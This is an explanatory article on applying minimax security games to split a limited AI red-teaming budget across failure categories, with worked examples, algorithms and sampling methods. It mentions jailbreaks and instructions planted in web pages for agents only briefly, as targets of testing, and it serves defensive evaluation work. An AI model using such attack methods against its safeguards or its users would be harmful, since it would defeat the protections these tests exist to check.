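# Dividing a limited red-teaming budget across failure categories: minimax allocation and when it can be computed

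## The allocation problem and the game that models it

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures before others exploit them. In AI red-teaming, one tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a chemical weapon, while another plants a hostile instruction in a web page that an AI agent will read. The developer lists the kinds of failure to test for, called failure categories, and must divide a limited amount of testing among them. Game theorists have used models called security games to study a similar problem for police forces and air marshals, who cannot guard everything at once.

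Developers now spend heavily on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests), along with searches for gaps by human experts and outside testers. The security startup Gray Swan publishes a record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers nine risk areas, 17 benchmarks and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Even budgets of this size are limited. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can test every possible failure because a language model's outputs are open-ended, and it proposes security games as a tool for AI oversight.

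Rarer failures take more prompts to test for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts without a harmful answer it takes to double the odds that a model's harm rate is half of some feared level. If the feared level is one percent, 138 prompts are enough. If it is about 1.4 in 100,000, doubling the odds takes 100,000 prompts.

So the developer has to choose which categories to test, and often chooses by habit. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice tends to cover narrow slices of risk that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused a public controversy. An adversary has no reason to keep to those slices, and needs only one failure that the testers missed. The developer also doesn't know at the outset where the failures are. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft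 Research framework for automated red-teaming, treats the failure rate of every category as unknown and uses early results to choose later tests. In the basic security game, which is simpler, the developer settles the whole plan in advance and the adversary looks for a gap in it.

### A fixed plan and a random one

Suppose a developer lists five failure categories, A to E, with harm weights of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1. A harm weight, written φ, is the loss the developer expects if an adversary exploits a category that the testers did not cover. The budget B is 2, which is enough to cover two categories completely. When a category is completely covered, the testers find the exploitable failure and the engineers fix it. The adversary will exploit one category.

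Covering A and B is the best of the ten plans that commit to a particular pair. An adversary who knows or guesses this plan will attack C, and the developer will lose 5 for certain. Any other pair leaves A or B uncovered, so the developer would lose at least 8.

Suppose the developer now picks one of three plans at random (A and B, A and C, or B and C), each with probability one third. Each of the top three categories is then protected with probability two thirds.

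| Category | Harm weight | Expected loss if exploited: A and B always covered | Expected loss if exploited: random pair from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 2.67 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the lottery, the adversary does best by exploiting A, which gives an expected loss of 3.33. The best possible mix lowers the expected loss to about 2.35. In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) recommend that police randomize for the same reason: attackers who watch can exploit a predictable allocation of officers, dogs or checkpoints.

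The 3.33 is an average, but in one draw out of three A stays open, and an adversary who picks A then causes the full loss of 10. A developer who could not survive that loss might sensibly prefer a certain loss of 5; the standard theory assumes a developer who cares only about the expected loss. The draw must also stay secret. If the adversary could see which pair was drawn, it would exploit the worst category still open, and the loss would average 7.67, well above the loss under the fixed plan.

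### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a single number (here the developer's loss) describes each outcome. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as a pair of categories to cover or one category to exploit. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, with stated probabilities.

A game small enough to solve by hand has only categories B and D, with harm weights 8 and 2, and a budget that covers one of them. The developer's losses are these:

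| | Adversary exploits B | Adversary exploits D |
|---|---|---|
| Developer covers B | 0 | 2 |
| Developer covers D | 8 | 0 |

The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the developer covers B, the adversary prefers D. The developer then prefers to cover D, so the adversary switches back to B. A developer that has to commit first can limit its loss to 2 by covering B, but an adversary that has to commit first can't guarantee causing any loss, because the developer will cover whichever category it picks.

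Mixed strategies close this gap between 0 and 2. Suppose the developer covers B with probability p. The developer's expected loss is then 8(1 − p) if the adversary exploits B and 2p if it exploits D. As p rises, the first loss falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 8(1 − p) = 2p gives p = 0.8 and an expected loss of 1.6, whichever category the adversary chooses.

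The same calculation works for the adversary. If it exploits B with probability q, the developer's expected loss is 2(1 − q) from covering B and 8q from covering D. The adversary wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, which happens at q = 0.2, and the expected loss is again 1.6. The adversary therefore exploits D 80% of the time, even though D does only a quarter as much harm as B, because the developer covers B so heavily.

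The two calculations agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Under the theorem, the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can force, provided both may use mixed strategies. This common number is the value of the game, v. A pair of strategies that achieves it is a saddle point, from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy. In *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020) state the theorem in terms of what each side can guarantee. The attacker can gain at least v on average whatever the defender does, and the defender can limit the average loss to at most v whatever the attacker does.

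The defender's guarantee is the one a developer can use, because it holds against an adversary of any skill, even one who has read the probabilities in the plan, as long as the actual draw stays hidden. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that for finite two-person zero-sum games, the Stackelberg solution, the minimax solution and the equilibrium of simultaneous play give the same answer.

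### From plans to coverage

The developer has only ten pure strategies in the five-category game, but the number grows rapidly with the size of the game. Kiekintveld and colleagues count 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets, where each target corresponds to a failure category. That is too many plans to list with a probability for each.

Plans affect the expected loss only through coverage. The coverage c of a category is the probability, from 0 to 1, that testers have found its exploitable failure and engineers have fixed it. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that include the category. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender protects targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half, so the three coverages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. A plan's audit mix is the list of coverage levels it produces. The lottery over A, B and C has the audit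 mix (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, 0), whose entries add up to the budget of 2.

If the adversary exploits category i, the developer's expected loss is φᵢ(1 − cᵢ), the harm weight times the probability that the category is still open. This is the residual harm of the category. The developer's problem is then to choose the coverages so that the largest residual harm is as small as possible:

minimise over c the maximum over i of φᵢ(1 − cᵢ), with 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1 and Σcᵢ ≤ B.

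The audit mix that solves it is the minimax allocation. A problem with 100 categories now has 100 unknowns.

### What the basic model takes for granted

Several simplifying assumptions keep the problem this small. The first is that the developer has a complete list of failure categories, which real developers lack. Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to anticipate every relevant failure because models, products and attack methods keep changing. A category missing from the list gets no deliberate coverage, and its harm isn't counted in the value of the game, so the value can be low even when the risk is large.

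In the game, both sides also know the harm weights. Emadi and Bhattacharya assume this explicitly. Korzhyk and colleagues call the usual premise that each player knows the other's payoffs "at best an approximation of the truth", and they had airports and flights in mind, where the possible losses are at least familiar.

The model with harm weights assumes that coverage protects perfectly, so it sets both players' payoffs at a covered target to zero. In a general security game, an attack on a covered target still has consequences. In one example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender loses 20 and the attacker gains 30 at an uncovered target, while the defender gains 5 and the attacker loses 10 at a covered one. For an AI developer, perfect protection means that testers who cover a category find every failure in it and that the fixes hold.

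In a zero-sum game, the adversary's gain equals the developer's loss. Researchers disagree about how often this holds, even for airport security. Korzhyk and colleagues write that deployed security games are not zero-sum, citing the point that an attacker may care about an attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. In *The Mysteries of Security Games*, Xu (2016) counts some deployed systems as zero-sum, such as metro ticket inspection, where the inspector gains exactly the fine that an evader pays. A fraudster who uses a model to steal from the developer fits the zero-sum assumption fairly well, but someone who breaks a chatbot to amuse friends does not. The minimax guarantee holds in both cases because it limits the developer's loss whatever the adversary wants, but the plan may be needlessly pessimistic against the second kind of adversary.

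Finally, the categories are independent, so an hour spent testing one does not help with another, and no failure makes another worse. Kim and colleagues describe independent payoffs as a common assumption that makes equilibria efficient to compute. They also concede that many tasks for language models are compositional, which leaves it unclear how to represent a combined vulnerability as a target.

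### Two meanings of "additive"

Researchers often describe security games of this type as additive, and the word can refer to two different properties.

One property is that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender covers it, as in the model of Kiekintveld and colleagues. When the adversary exploits C, the developer loses 5 if C is open and nothing if it is covered, whether or not D is open. The property would fail if an open D gave the adversary a foothold that made C twice as damaging.

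The other assumption is that losses add. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, define a game as additive when the payoff for a set of attacked targets equals the sum of the payoffs for the individual targets. Suppose the developer has covered A and B, and the adversary exploits A, C and D together. The loss is 0 + 5 + 2 = 7. Additivity would fail if C and D did the same damage to the same people, so that the second added nothing, or if the two together allowed an attack that neither allows alone. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, study games without this assumption.

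When the adversary exploits a single category, the sum has one term, so the sum rule imposes no constraint. Clanin and Bhattacharya nevertheless list the 2009 model of Kiekintveld and colleagues, in which the attacker strikes one target, among games with additive payoffs. Their informal definition combines the two properties in one sentence, although the name "additive payoffs" fits the sum rule better. This doesn't affect their mathematics, but the distinction matters to a developer. As long as the adversary exploits one category, the developer needs to know whether the harm from one category depends on the state of the others, but not whether harms add up.

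### Where the model comes from

Clanin and Bhattacharya place security games in a long line of games about dividing limited resources. An early example is the Colonel Blotto game, which Gross and Wagner analysed in 1950. Two commanders split their troops across several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. In inspection games, which researchers used to model arms control and border patrols, one player is an inspector who cannot be everywhere. In search games, which Rufus Isaacs introduced in his 1965 book *Differential Games*, a searcher with limited means looks for a hidden target. Red-teaming resembles a search game because testers look for a failure whose location they do not know, though usually nobody hid it.

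Security games took their present form around 2009. The police at Los Angeles International Airport already had a tool for randomly placing checkpoints and dog patrols. Its designers had solved the game by listing all of the roughly 800 ways to assign dogs to terminals. That method was impractical for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which faced some 29,000 flights a day. Kiekintveld and colleagues replaced the list of assignments with coverage probabilities, and according to Clanin and Bhattacharya, every efficient method for additive security games now relies on such a compact description. Xu names the US Coast Guard, which patrols ports, as another user.

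An airport can randomly draw a new plan every morning, so an attacker who scouts on Monday can learn how likely each plan is on Tuesday, but not which one will be drawn. A released model keeps the vulnerabilities its testers missed until somebody patches them, so an adversary can keep trying to find them. OpenAI has committed to running automated red-teaming continuously during deployment and retesting after each fix, which narrows this difference somewhat.

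## Computing the mix when the adversary exploits one category

The developer wants the audit mix that minimizes the largest residual harm. One way to start is to pick a ceiling for the expected loss and work out how much coverage is needed to stay within it. In the five-category example, with harm weights of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, suppose the ceiling is 3. Category A then needs coverage of 0.7, because 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3. B needs 0.625 and C needs 0.4. D and E need none, since even untested they would cause losses of only 2 and 1 if exploited. The total is 1.725, which fits within the budget of 2. A ceiling of 2 would require coverages of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, for a total of 2.15, which exceeds the budget. The lowest ceiling the budget allows is therefore between 2 and 3.

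### Covered categories end with equal residual harm

Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, find the exact answer by considering when moving coverage between categories would lower the worst loss. Suppose some category has coverage, but its residual harm is below the largest on the list. The developer could take a little coverage from it and spread it over the categories with the largest residual harm. Their residual harm would fall, and the first category's would rise slightly but stay below the old maximum. The worst loss would fall, so the original mix can't have been the best.

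In the best mix, then, every category with any coverage has the same residual harm, v, and every category without coverage has a harm weight of v or less. For a covered category, φ(1 − c) = v, which gives

c = 1 − v/φ.

The categories with some coverage form the active set. If there are n of them, their coverages must add up to the budget, so n − v·Σ(1/φ) = B. Solving for v gives

v = (n − B) / Σ(1/φ),

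where the sum runs over the active set only.

In the example, the active set is A, B and C. The sum of 1/φ is 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.425, so v = (3 − 2)/0.425 = 2.353. The coverages are 0.765 for A, 0.706 for B, 0.529 for C, and 0 for D and E.

Even A, the most harmful category, goes uncovered almost a quarter of the time. As long as v is above zero, 1 − v/φ is below 1, so no category is certain to be covered unless the developer can cover them all. This result assumes that coverage protects perfectly. Lerma and colleagues also solve a more general game in which an attacker may still gain something at a covered target. In that game, the defender may guard the most valuable targets all the time, moderately valuable ones some of the time, and the least valuable ones never.

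### Finding the active set

The formula for v works only once the developer knows which categories belong in the sum. A short procedure finds them:

1. Sort the categories by harm weight and start with all of them in the set.
2. Compute v from the formula.
3. Drop every category whose harm weight is below v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining category has a harm weight of at least v.

The example takes three rounds.

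| Categories in the set | n − B | Σ(1/φ) | v | Category to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 1.925 | 1.558 | E (weight 1) |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0.925 | 2.162 | D (weight 2) |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.425 | 2.353 | none |

In the first round, the formula gives E a coverage of 1 − 1.558/1 = −0.558. Coverage can't be negative, but using this value in the calculation adds budget to the other categories, which makes v too low. Dropping E corrects this and raises v.

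The value v rises each time the procedure drops a category. Let S be the sum of 1/φ over the remaining categories, so that n − B = vS. Dropping a category with weight φ changes the value to (vS − 1)/(S − 1/φ), which is larger than v exactly when φ is smaller than v. The weight of a dropped category is therefore also below every later value, so the category never has to be restored. The procedure ends after at most as many rounds as there are categories.

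A category just above the threshold gets little coverage. If D's harm weight were 2.5 instead of 2, D would join the active set with a coverage of 0.03, and v would be 2.424. A small error in a harm weight near the threshold therefore changes the mix only slightly.

### Why no other plan does better

The adversary's strategy also proves that 2.353 is the lowest expected loss the developer can guarantee. Suppose the adversary chooses at random among A, B and C with probabilities proportional to 1/φ, which are 0.235 for A, 0.294 for B and 0.471 for C. Each category left open then adds 2.353 to the developer's expected loss, since 10 × 0.235, 8 × 0.294 and 5 × 0.471 all equal 2.353 up to rounding. The developer can cover only two categories, so at least one stays open and the expected loss is at least 2.353.

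The same reasoning works for any list. Each open category in the active set adds 1/Σ(1/φ) to the expected loss. The developer's total coverage is B, so at least n − B of these categories stay open on average. The expected loss is therefore at least (n − B)/Σ(1/φ). This bound equals v, the loss the developer can guarantee, so the two strategies form a saddle point. Emadi and Bhattacharya derive the same attack probabilities for a more general game where the adversary may exploit several categories at once.

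### Comparison with simpler rules

A developer unfamiliar with security games might divide the budget evenly, cover the two worst categories, or fund each category in proportion to its harm weight. The table compares these rules, and the random pair from the previous section, with the minimax allocation.

| Rule | Coverage of A, B, C, D, E | Worst expected loss | Where the adversary causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
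| Even split | 0.4 each | 6 | A |
| A and B for certain | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | C |
| Random pair from A, B and C | 0.667, 0.667, 0.667, 0, 0 | 3.33 | A |
| In proportion to harm | 0.769, 0.615, 0.385, 0.154, 0.077 | 3.08 | B or C |
| Minimax allocation | 0.765, 0.706, 0.529, 0, 0 | 2.35 | A, B or C |

The proportional rule does best of the simple rules, but its worst loss is still 31% above the minimum, partly because it gives 0.23 of coverage to D and E. Leaving them out and dividing the budget among A, B and C in proportion to harm lowers the worst loss only to 2.83, because A then gets too much and C too little. In the minimax allocation, coverage rises with harm but much less than proportionally. For example, C gets 69% as much coverage as A although it does half as much harm.

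Proportional shares can also be impossible to carry out. If A's harm weight were 20, its share of the budget would be 1.11, which is more than complete coverage.

### Why D and E get nothing

In this model, testing the two categories left out of the mix would increase the harm the adversary can do, though many red teams would be uneasy about leaving known failure categories untested. Suppose the developer moves 0.1 of coverage from A to D. D's residual harm falls from 2 to 1.8, which doesn't help because the adversary already had better options than D. A's residual harm rises from 2.353 to 3.353, so the adversary will now exploit A. Kiekintveld and colleagues make the general point that adding coverage to a target outside the attack set (the targets with the highest expected payoff for the attacker) doesn't change either side's payoff.

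The argument applies only to deliberate adversaries. If ordinary users run into D by accident every day, the developer has a reason to test for it that this game leaves out. The model also assumes that coverage costs the same in every category, so it can't account for a test for E that costs almost nothing.

### Why the adversary most often exploits C

At the saddle point, the adversary exploits C 47% of the time and A 24% of the time, although A does twice as much harm as C. As in the two-category game of the previous section, heavier coverage offsets the greater harm, so the adversary expects the same result from A, B and C.

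When the adversary's probabilities are proportional to 1/φ, an extra unit of coverage is worth the same in each of the three categories, so the developer has no reason to move any. If the adversary chose A more than 24% of the time, the developer could lower its expected loss by moving coverage to A. An adversary who has read the audit mix before acting doesn't need to randomise and can pick one of the three. Kiekintveld and colleagues restrict their attacker to a single target for this reason.

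Counts of past attacks are therefore a poor guide to where to test. If a developer saw that C was attacked most often and moved 0.1 of coverage from A to C, A's residual harm would again rise to 3.353.

### What more budget buys

With categories A, B and C in the active set, v = (3 − B)/0.425, where B is the budget, so each extra unit of budget lowers the expected loss by 1/0.425 = 2.353. (This equals the current v only because 3 − B is 1 here.) The rate holds until the budget reaches 2.15, where v has fallen to 2, the harm weight of D. Above that budget, the developer also has to cover D, and each further unit is spread over four categories.

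| Budget | Active set | Fall in v per extra unit of budget | v at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 to 0.875 | A, B | 4.44 | 5 |
| 0.875 to 2.15 | A, B, C | 2.35 | 2 |
| 2.15 to 3.075 | A, B, C, D | 1.08 | 1 |
| 3.075 to 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.52 | 0 |

A fractional budget makes sense as an average. With a budget of 2.15, for example, the developer could cover three categories in 15% of draws and two in the rest.

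The returns diminish quickly. The first full unit of budget lowers the worst expected loss from 10 to 4.71, the second to 2.35 and the third to 1.08. A developer who can price a unit of coverage in the same currency as the harm weights can use the third column to decide when to stop buying. At a price of 1.5, it would stop at 2.15 units. Removing the final loss of 1 is the most expensive step and takes almost two more units.

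### Algorithms for long lists

A spreadsheet is enough to compute the mix for five categories, or for fifty. The list gets much longer when a red team splits its categories more finely. For example, 50 kinds of harm tested in 40 languages with 20 attack techniques make 40,000 combinations.

The most general way to compute the mix is a linear program, which minimises or maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. For the zero-sum game, *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) uses one variable for the coverage of each target and one for the defender's payoff, which may not exceed the expected payoff at any target. In red-teaming terms, the program minimises v while keeping it at or above the residual harm in every category. Standard software solves such programs efficiently.

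Kiekintveld and colleagues designed the ERASER algorithm (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources) to also work when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. It takes four payoffs for each target, the defender's and the attacker's when the target is covered and when it is not. It also gives each target a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker chooses it. The solver finds the best coverages for the defender, given that the attacker picks a target with the highest expected payoff for itself. Clanin and Bhattacharya describe ERASER as the first efficient algorithm for a Stackelberg equilibrium in security games with a single attack. But yes-or-no variables are slow to handle because a solver may have to try many combinations of them.

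ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference), from the same paper, does without a solver. It requires only that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, a condition the red-teaming game meets. It builds the active set from the top, starting with the most attractive target and adding the next one at each step. In the five-category example it would run like this:

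- To bring A's residual harm down to 8, level with B, it gives A a coverage of 0.2.
- To bring A and B down to 5, level with C, it raises their coverages to 0.5 and 0.375. The total is now 0.875.
- To bring A, B and C down to 2, level with D, it would need a total of 2.15, which is over the budget.
- It therefore leaves D out and divides the remaining 1.125 among A, B and C in proportion to 1/φ, which keeps their residual harms equal.

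The result is 0.765, 0.706 and 0.529, as before. The intermediate totals are the budgets in the table above at which the active set grows.

Kiekintveld and colleagues timed their algorithms on randomly generated games, using a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. They compared these with DOBSS, the fastest earlier algorithm for general Stackelberg games, which needs a list of every possible plan.

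| Algorithm | Targets | Resources | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 20 | 5 | 4.68 minutes |
| ERASER | 20 | 5 | 0.002 seconds |
| ERASER | 3,000 | 25 | 13.30 minutes |
| ORIGAMI | 3,000 | 25 | seconds |
| ORIGAMI | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.51 hours |

The game with 3,000 targets has roughly 10⁶⁰ possible plans. The main ORIGAMI tests went up to 40,000 targets and 1,000 resources. The million-target game was run once, while most of the other figures are averages over 20 games. The gain is modest on a small problem. With real data from Los Angeles International Airport, where six dog units guard eight terminals, ERASER took 0.23 seconds and DOBSS took 0.94.

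Lerma and colleagues later found a faster method for the case of perfect protection. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of targets, while ORIGAMI's can grow with the square of that number. The method avoids sorting the whole list of categories by testing a guess about where the active set ends. It finds the median harm weight, assumes that the active set consists of the categories with weights at or above the median, and computes v.

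If v is lower than the largest weight left out, the set is too small, and every category at or above the median belongs in it. If v is higher than the smallest weight included, the set is too large, and every category below the median is out. Otherwise the guess was right. Each wrong guess settles about half of the undecided categories, so the total work is at most about n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2n. In the example, the median weight is 5, the guess is A, B and C, and v is 2.353, which lies between 2 and 5, so the method finishes in one step. For the general game with imperfect protection, the paper's algorithm takes time proportional to n log n.

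Computing power is therefore no obstacle to using the basic model. A team with 40,000 combinations would find it far harder to estimate a harm weight for each than to compute the mix from those weights.

### Turning the mix into a random plan

The audit mix sets how often to cover each category, but the developer has to test a specific pair each time. In the example, the lottery that matches the mix picks A and B with probability 0.471, A and C with 0.294, and B and C with 0.235. A is then covered with probability 0.471 + 0.294 = 0.765, and the sums for B and C also match the mix.

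Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, introduced a simple way to find such a lottery for any list, now known as comb sampling. Xu and colleagues explain it with buckets of height 1, one for each category the budget can cover. The developer pours in the coverages one after another. A fills the first bucket up to 0.765. Of B's 0.706, 0.235 tops up the first bucket and 0.471 goes to the bottom of the second. C's 0.529 fills the rest. The developer then draws a random height between 0 and 1 and covers the category at that height in each bucket.

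| Height drawn | First bucket | Second bucket | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.471 | A | B | 0.471 |
| 0.471 to 0.765 | A | C | 0.294 |
| 0.765 to 1 | B | C | 0.235 |

B's coverage is at most 1, so its two pieces never overlap and no height can select B twice. With n targets, comb sampling uses at most n + 1 different plans, which is at most 101 of the 1.7 × 10¹³ possible plans in the earlier example with 100 targets and 10 guards.

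Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that a suitable lottery exists for every list of coverages that respects the budget. They treat the possible lists as points in a geometric shape with flat sides. At each corner of the shape, every coverage is either 0 or 1, so each corner is a definite plan. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the lottery's probabilities.

Comb sampling assumes that any tester can cover any category, but one team may know chemistry and another computer security. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, handle such differences by first computing the probability that each team tests each category. These probabilities form a table with a row for each team and a column for each category, and no row or column adds up to more than 1. By the Birkhoff–von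 Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted average of definite assignments, in which each team has at most one category and no two teams share one. An algorithm can find the assignments and their weights in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. In the example, the two buckets can stand for two teams. The second bucket never contains A, so the same lottery works even if the second team can't test A. The difficulty returns when one test suite covers several categories.

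McCann and Dahan (2025) use this two-step approach to study a zero-sum inspection game in which neither side knows exactly what resources the other has. They first work out how likely detection should be at each location, then coordinate the inspector's resources to match those probabilities.

Different lotteries can produce the same coverages, and the choice between them matters if the adversary learns part of the draw. Xu and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, in which the best coverages are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 and the defender's expected payoff is 0. One lottery covers targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. An attacker who sees whether target 1 has a guard can work out where both guards are, and the defender's payoff drops to −4/3. Another lottery with the same coverages spreads the probability over all six pairs,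 and the payoff drops only to −8/9. If the defender knows about the leak and can change the coverages as well, it can achieve −1/3.

Xu, Tambe and colleagues (2017), in *The Curse of Correlation in Security Games and Principle of Max-Entropy*, prove that whenever a defender guards a target only some of the time, an attacker who sees whether it is guarded learns something about the other targets. They recommend choosing the lottery with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, from those that are optimal when no such information leaks. In a patrol with two rangers and four areas, this choice cut their measure of how much one morning observation reveals about the afternoon from 1.31 to 0.17. Standard methods such as comb sampling use few plans, which makes them quick to compute but makes the plan in use easier to infer. A remedy from the 2015 paper that takes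 little computation is to shuffle the order of the targets before every draw.

Shuffling doesn't help in the five-category example, because only one lottery produces the right coverages. An adversary that learns nothing about the draw can cause an expected loss of 2.35. The expected loss rises to 4.71 if the adversary can find out whether A is open before choosing, and to 7.06 if it sees the whole draw.

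## Computing the mix when the adversary exploits several categories

An adversary who has found one way to misuse a model can also use others. Security researchers extended their games to several simultaneous attacks because terrorists often strike in more than one place at once, as on 11 September 2001 and in Mumbai in 2008. Suppose that the adversary exploits k categories together, and that the developer loses the sum of the harm weights of the exploited categories that are still open. Assuming that losses add in this way imposes no constraint when only one category is exploited, but with several, whether the game is easy or intractable to compute depends on it.

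The full game can be written as a table in which each row is a set of categories the adversary might exploit and each column is a set the developer might cover. With 20 categories, of which the adversary exploits 3 and the developer covers 5, the table has 1,140 rows and 15,504 columns, or about 17.7 million entries. Doubling the list to 40 categories raises the number of entries to 6.5 billion. A linear program for the whole table needs a variable for every row and a constraint for every column.

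### One number per category for each side

Additive payoffs make the table unnecessary. Category i adds φᵢ to the loss whenever the adversary exploits it and the developer has left it open. Neither side sees the other's draw, so if the adversary exploits category i with probability aᵢ, the category contributes aᵢφᵢ(1 − cᵢ) on average. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives

expected loss = Σ aᵢφᵢ(1 − cᵢ).

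The formula uses only each category's coverage and attack probability, not which categories the developer covers together or the adversary exploits together. In the 20-category game, 40 numbers therefore replace the 17.7 million entries. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) uses the same reduction for inspectors who sometimes miss an attack. There, the expected number of undetected attacks is the sum, over the network's components, of the probability that the attacker targets the component and escapes detection.

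The reduction fails if harms are not additive. Suppose that exploiting C and D together while both are open causes a loss of 10 instead of 5 + 2 = 7. The expected loss then depends on how often the adversary exploits them together, which the separate probabilities do not determine. An adversary who exploits each of them half the time might always combine them or never do so. With 20 categories, the developer would have to track 190 pairs, and also 1,140 triples if three failures can interact.

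The adversary must also be able to carry out a random plan that matches the list of probabilities. The probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, and Emadi and Bhattacharya prove by induction on the number of categories that these conditions are sufficient. Comb sampling, the bucket method from the previous section, shows this more directly, since with k buckets it turns any such list into a random plan.

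Other games of this kind can be solved in the same two steps, first finding the numbers and then the lottery. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, study a hider who stores several items and a seeker who inspects several places, each with its own capacity and its own chance that a search succeeds. They find the numbers for each location by formula, then build the lottery over plans in time quadratic in the number of locations. The number of different plans it uses grows only linearly. Their method extends an algorithm that Dziubiński and Roy published in 2018 for a game almost identical to the red-teaming one, in which the seeker loses the value of every uninspected location that holds an object.

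### The sum of the k largest residual harms

An adversary who knows the audit mix will exploit the k categories with the largest residual harm. The developer therefore wants to

minimise over c the sum of the k largest values of φᵢ(1 − cᵢ), with 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1 and Σcᵢ ≤ B.

When k is 1, this is the same problem as in the previous section. The optimal mix there was 0.765 for A, 0.706 for B, 0.529 for C and 0 for D and E. It left residual harms of 2.353 in each of A, B and C, 2 in D and 1 in E.

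If the adversary exploits two categories, the same mix is still optimal and the loss doubles to 4.706, because the adversary takes two of the three categories tied at 2.353. If the developer moved coverage from C to A, the adversary would take B and C. To show that no other mix does better, suppose the adversary doubles its earlier attack probabilities, to 0.471 for A, 0.588 for B and 0.941 for C. Attack probability times harm weight is then 4.706 in all three, so by the same reasoning as before, the expected loss is at least 4.706.

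With three exploited categories this argument fails, because tripling the earlier probabilities would require the adversary to exploit C with probability 1.41, which is impossible. Under the old mix the adversary exploits A, B and C together, for a loss of 7.06. Because it exploits all three anyway, the developer can reduce this loss by moving coverage from C to A and B, where each unit of coverage prevents more harm. This helps until the residual harms of A and B fall to 2, the weight of D. Below that, the adversary would exploit D instead.

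The new mix is 0.8, 0.75, 0.45, 0 and 0. It leaves residual harms of 2, 2, 2.75, 2 and 1, and the three largest add up to 6.75.

The adversary can force an expected loss of 6.75 too. It can do this by exploiting A with probability 0.5, B with 0.625, C always, D with 0.875 and E never. Multiplying these probabilities by the harm weights gives 5, 5, 5, 1.75 and 0. The developer's best response is to cover two of A, B and C, which leaves 5 + 1.75 = 6.75.

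Comb sampling turns each of the two lists into a lottery over three plans, so the full calculation fits in a small table of the developer's losses.

| Developer covers | Adversary exploits A, B, C (probability 0.125) | A, C, D (0.375) | B, C, D (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (probability 0.55) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.75 |
| A and C (0.25) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6.75 |
| B and C (0.2) | 10 | 12 | 2 | 6.75 |
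| Average | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 | |

Every row and every column averages 6.75, so neither side can gain by changing the probabilities of these plans. Plans outside the table are worse for whichever side tries them. For example, a developer who covered A and D would lose 10 on average.

### What happens if the developer plans for the wrong number

As k rises further, the mix concentrates on the most harmful categories. When the adversary exploits four categories, the mix is 0.9, 0.875, 0.225, 0 and 0. When the adversary exploits all five, the developer no longer has to guess which ones will be exploited, so the best plan is to cover A and B with certainty, although that plan did badly against a single attack.

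A developer rarely knows k, the number of categories the adversary exploits. The next table gives the loss when the developer plans for the wrong k.

| Mix designed for | One exploited | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 2.35 | 4.71 | 7.06 | 9.06 | 10.06 |
| Three | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 8.75 | 9.75 |
| Four | 3.88 | 5.88 | 6.88 | 7.88 | 8.88 |
| Five | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

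In this example, planning for three categories is a precaution that adds little loss. It adds 0.40 if the adversary exploits one category and only 0.04 if it exploits two. With a plan for five, the loss from a single attack more than doubles.

### A few possible shapes, each with a formula

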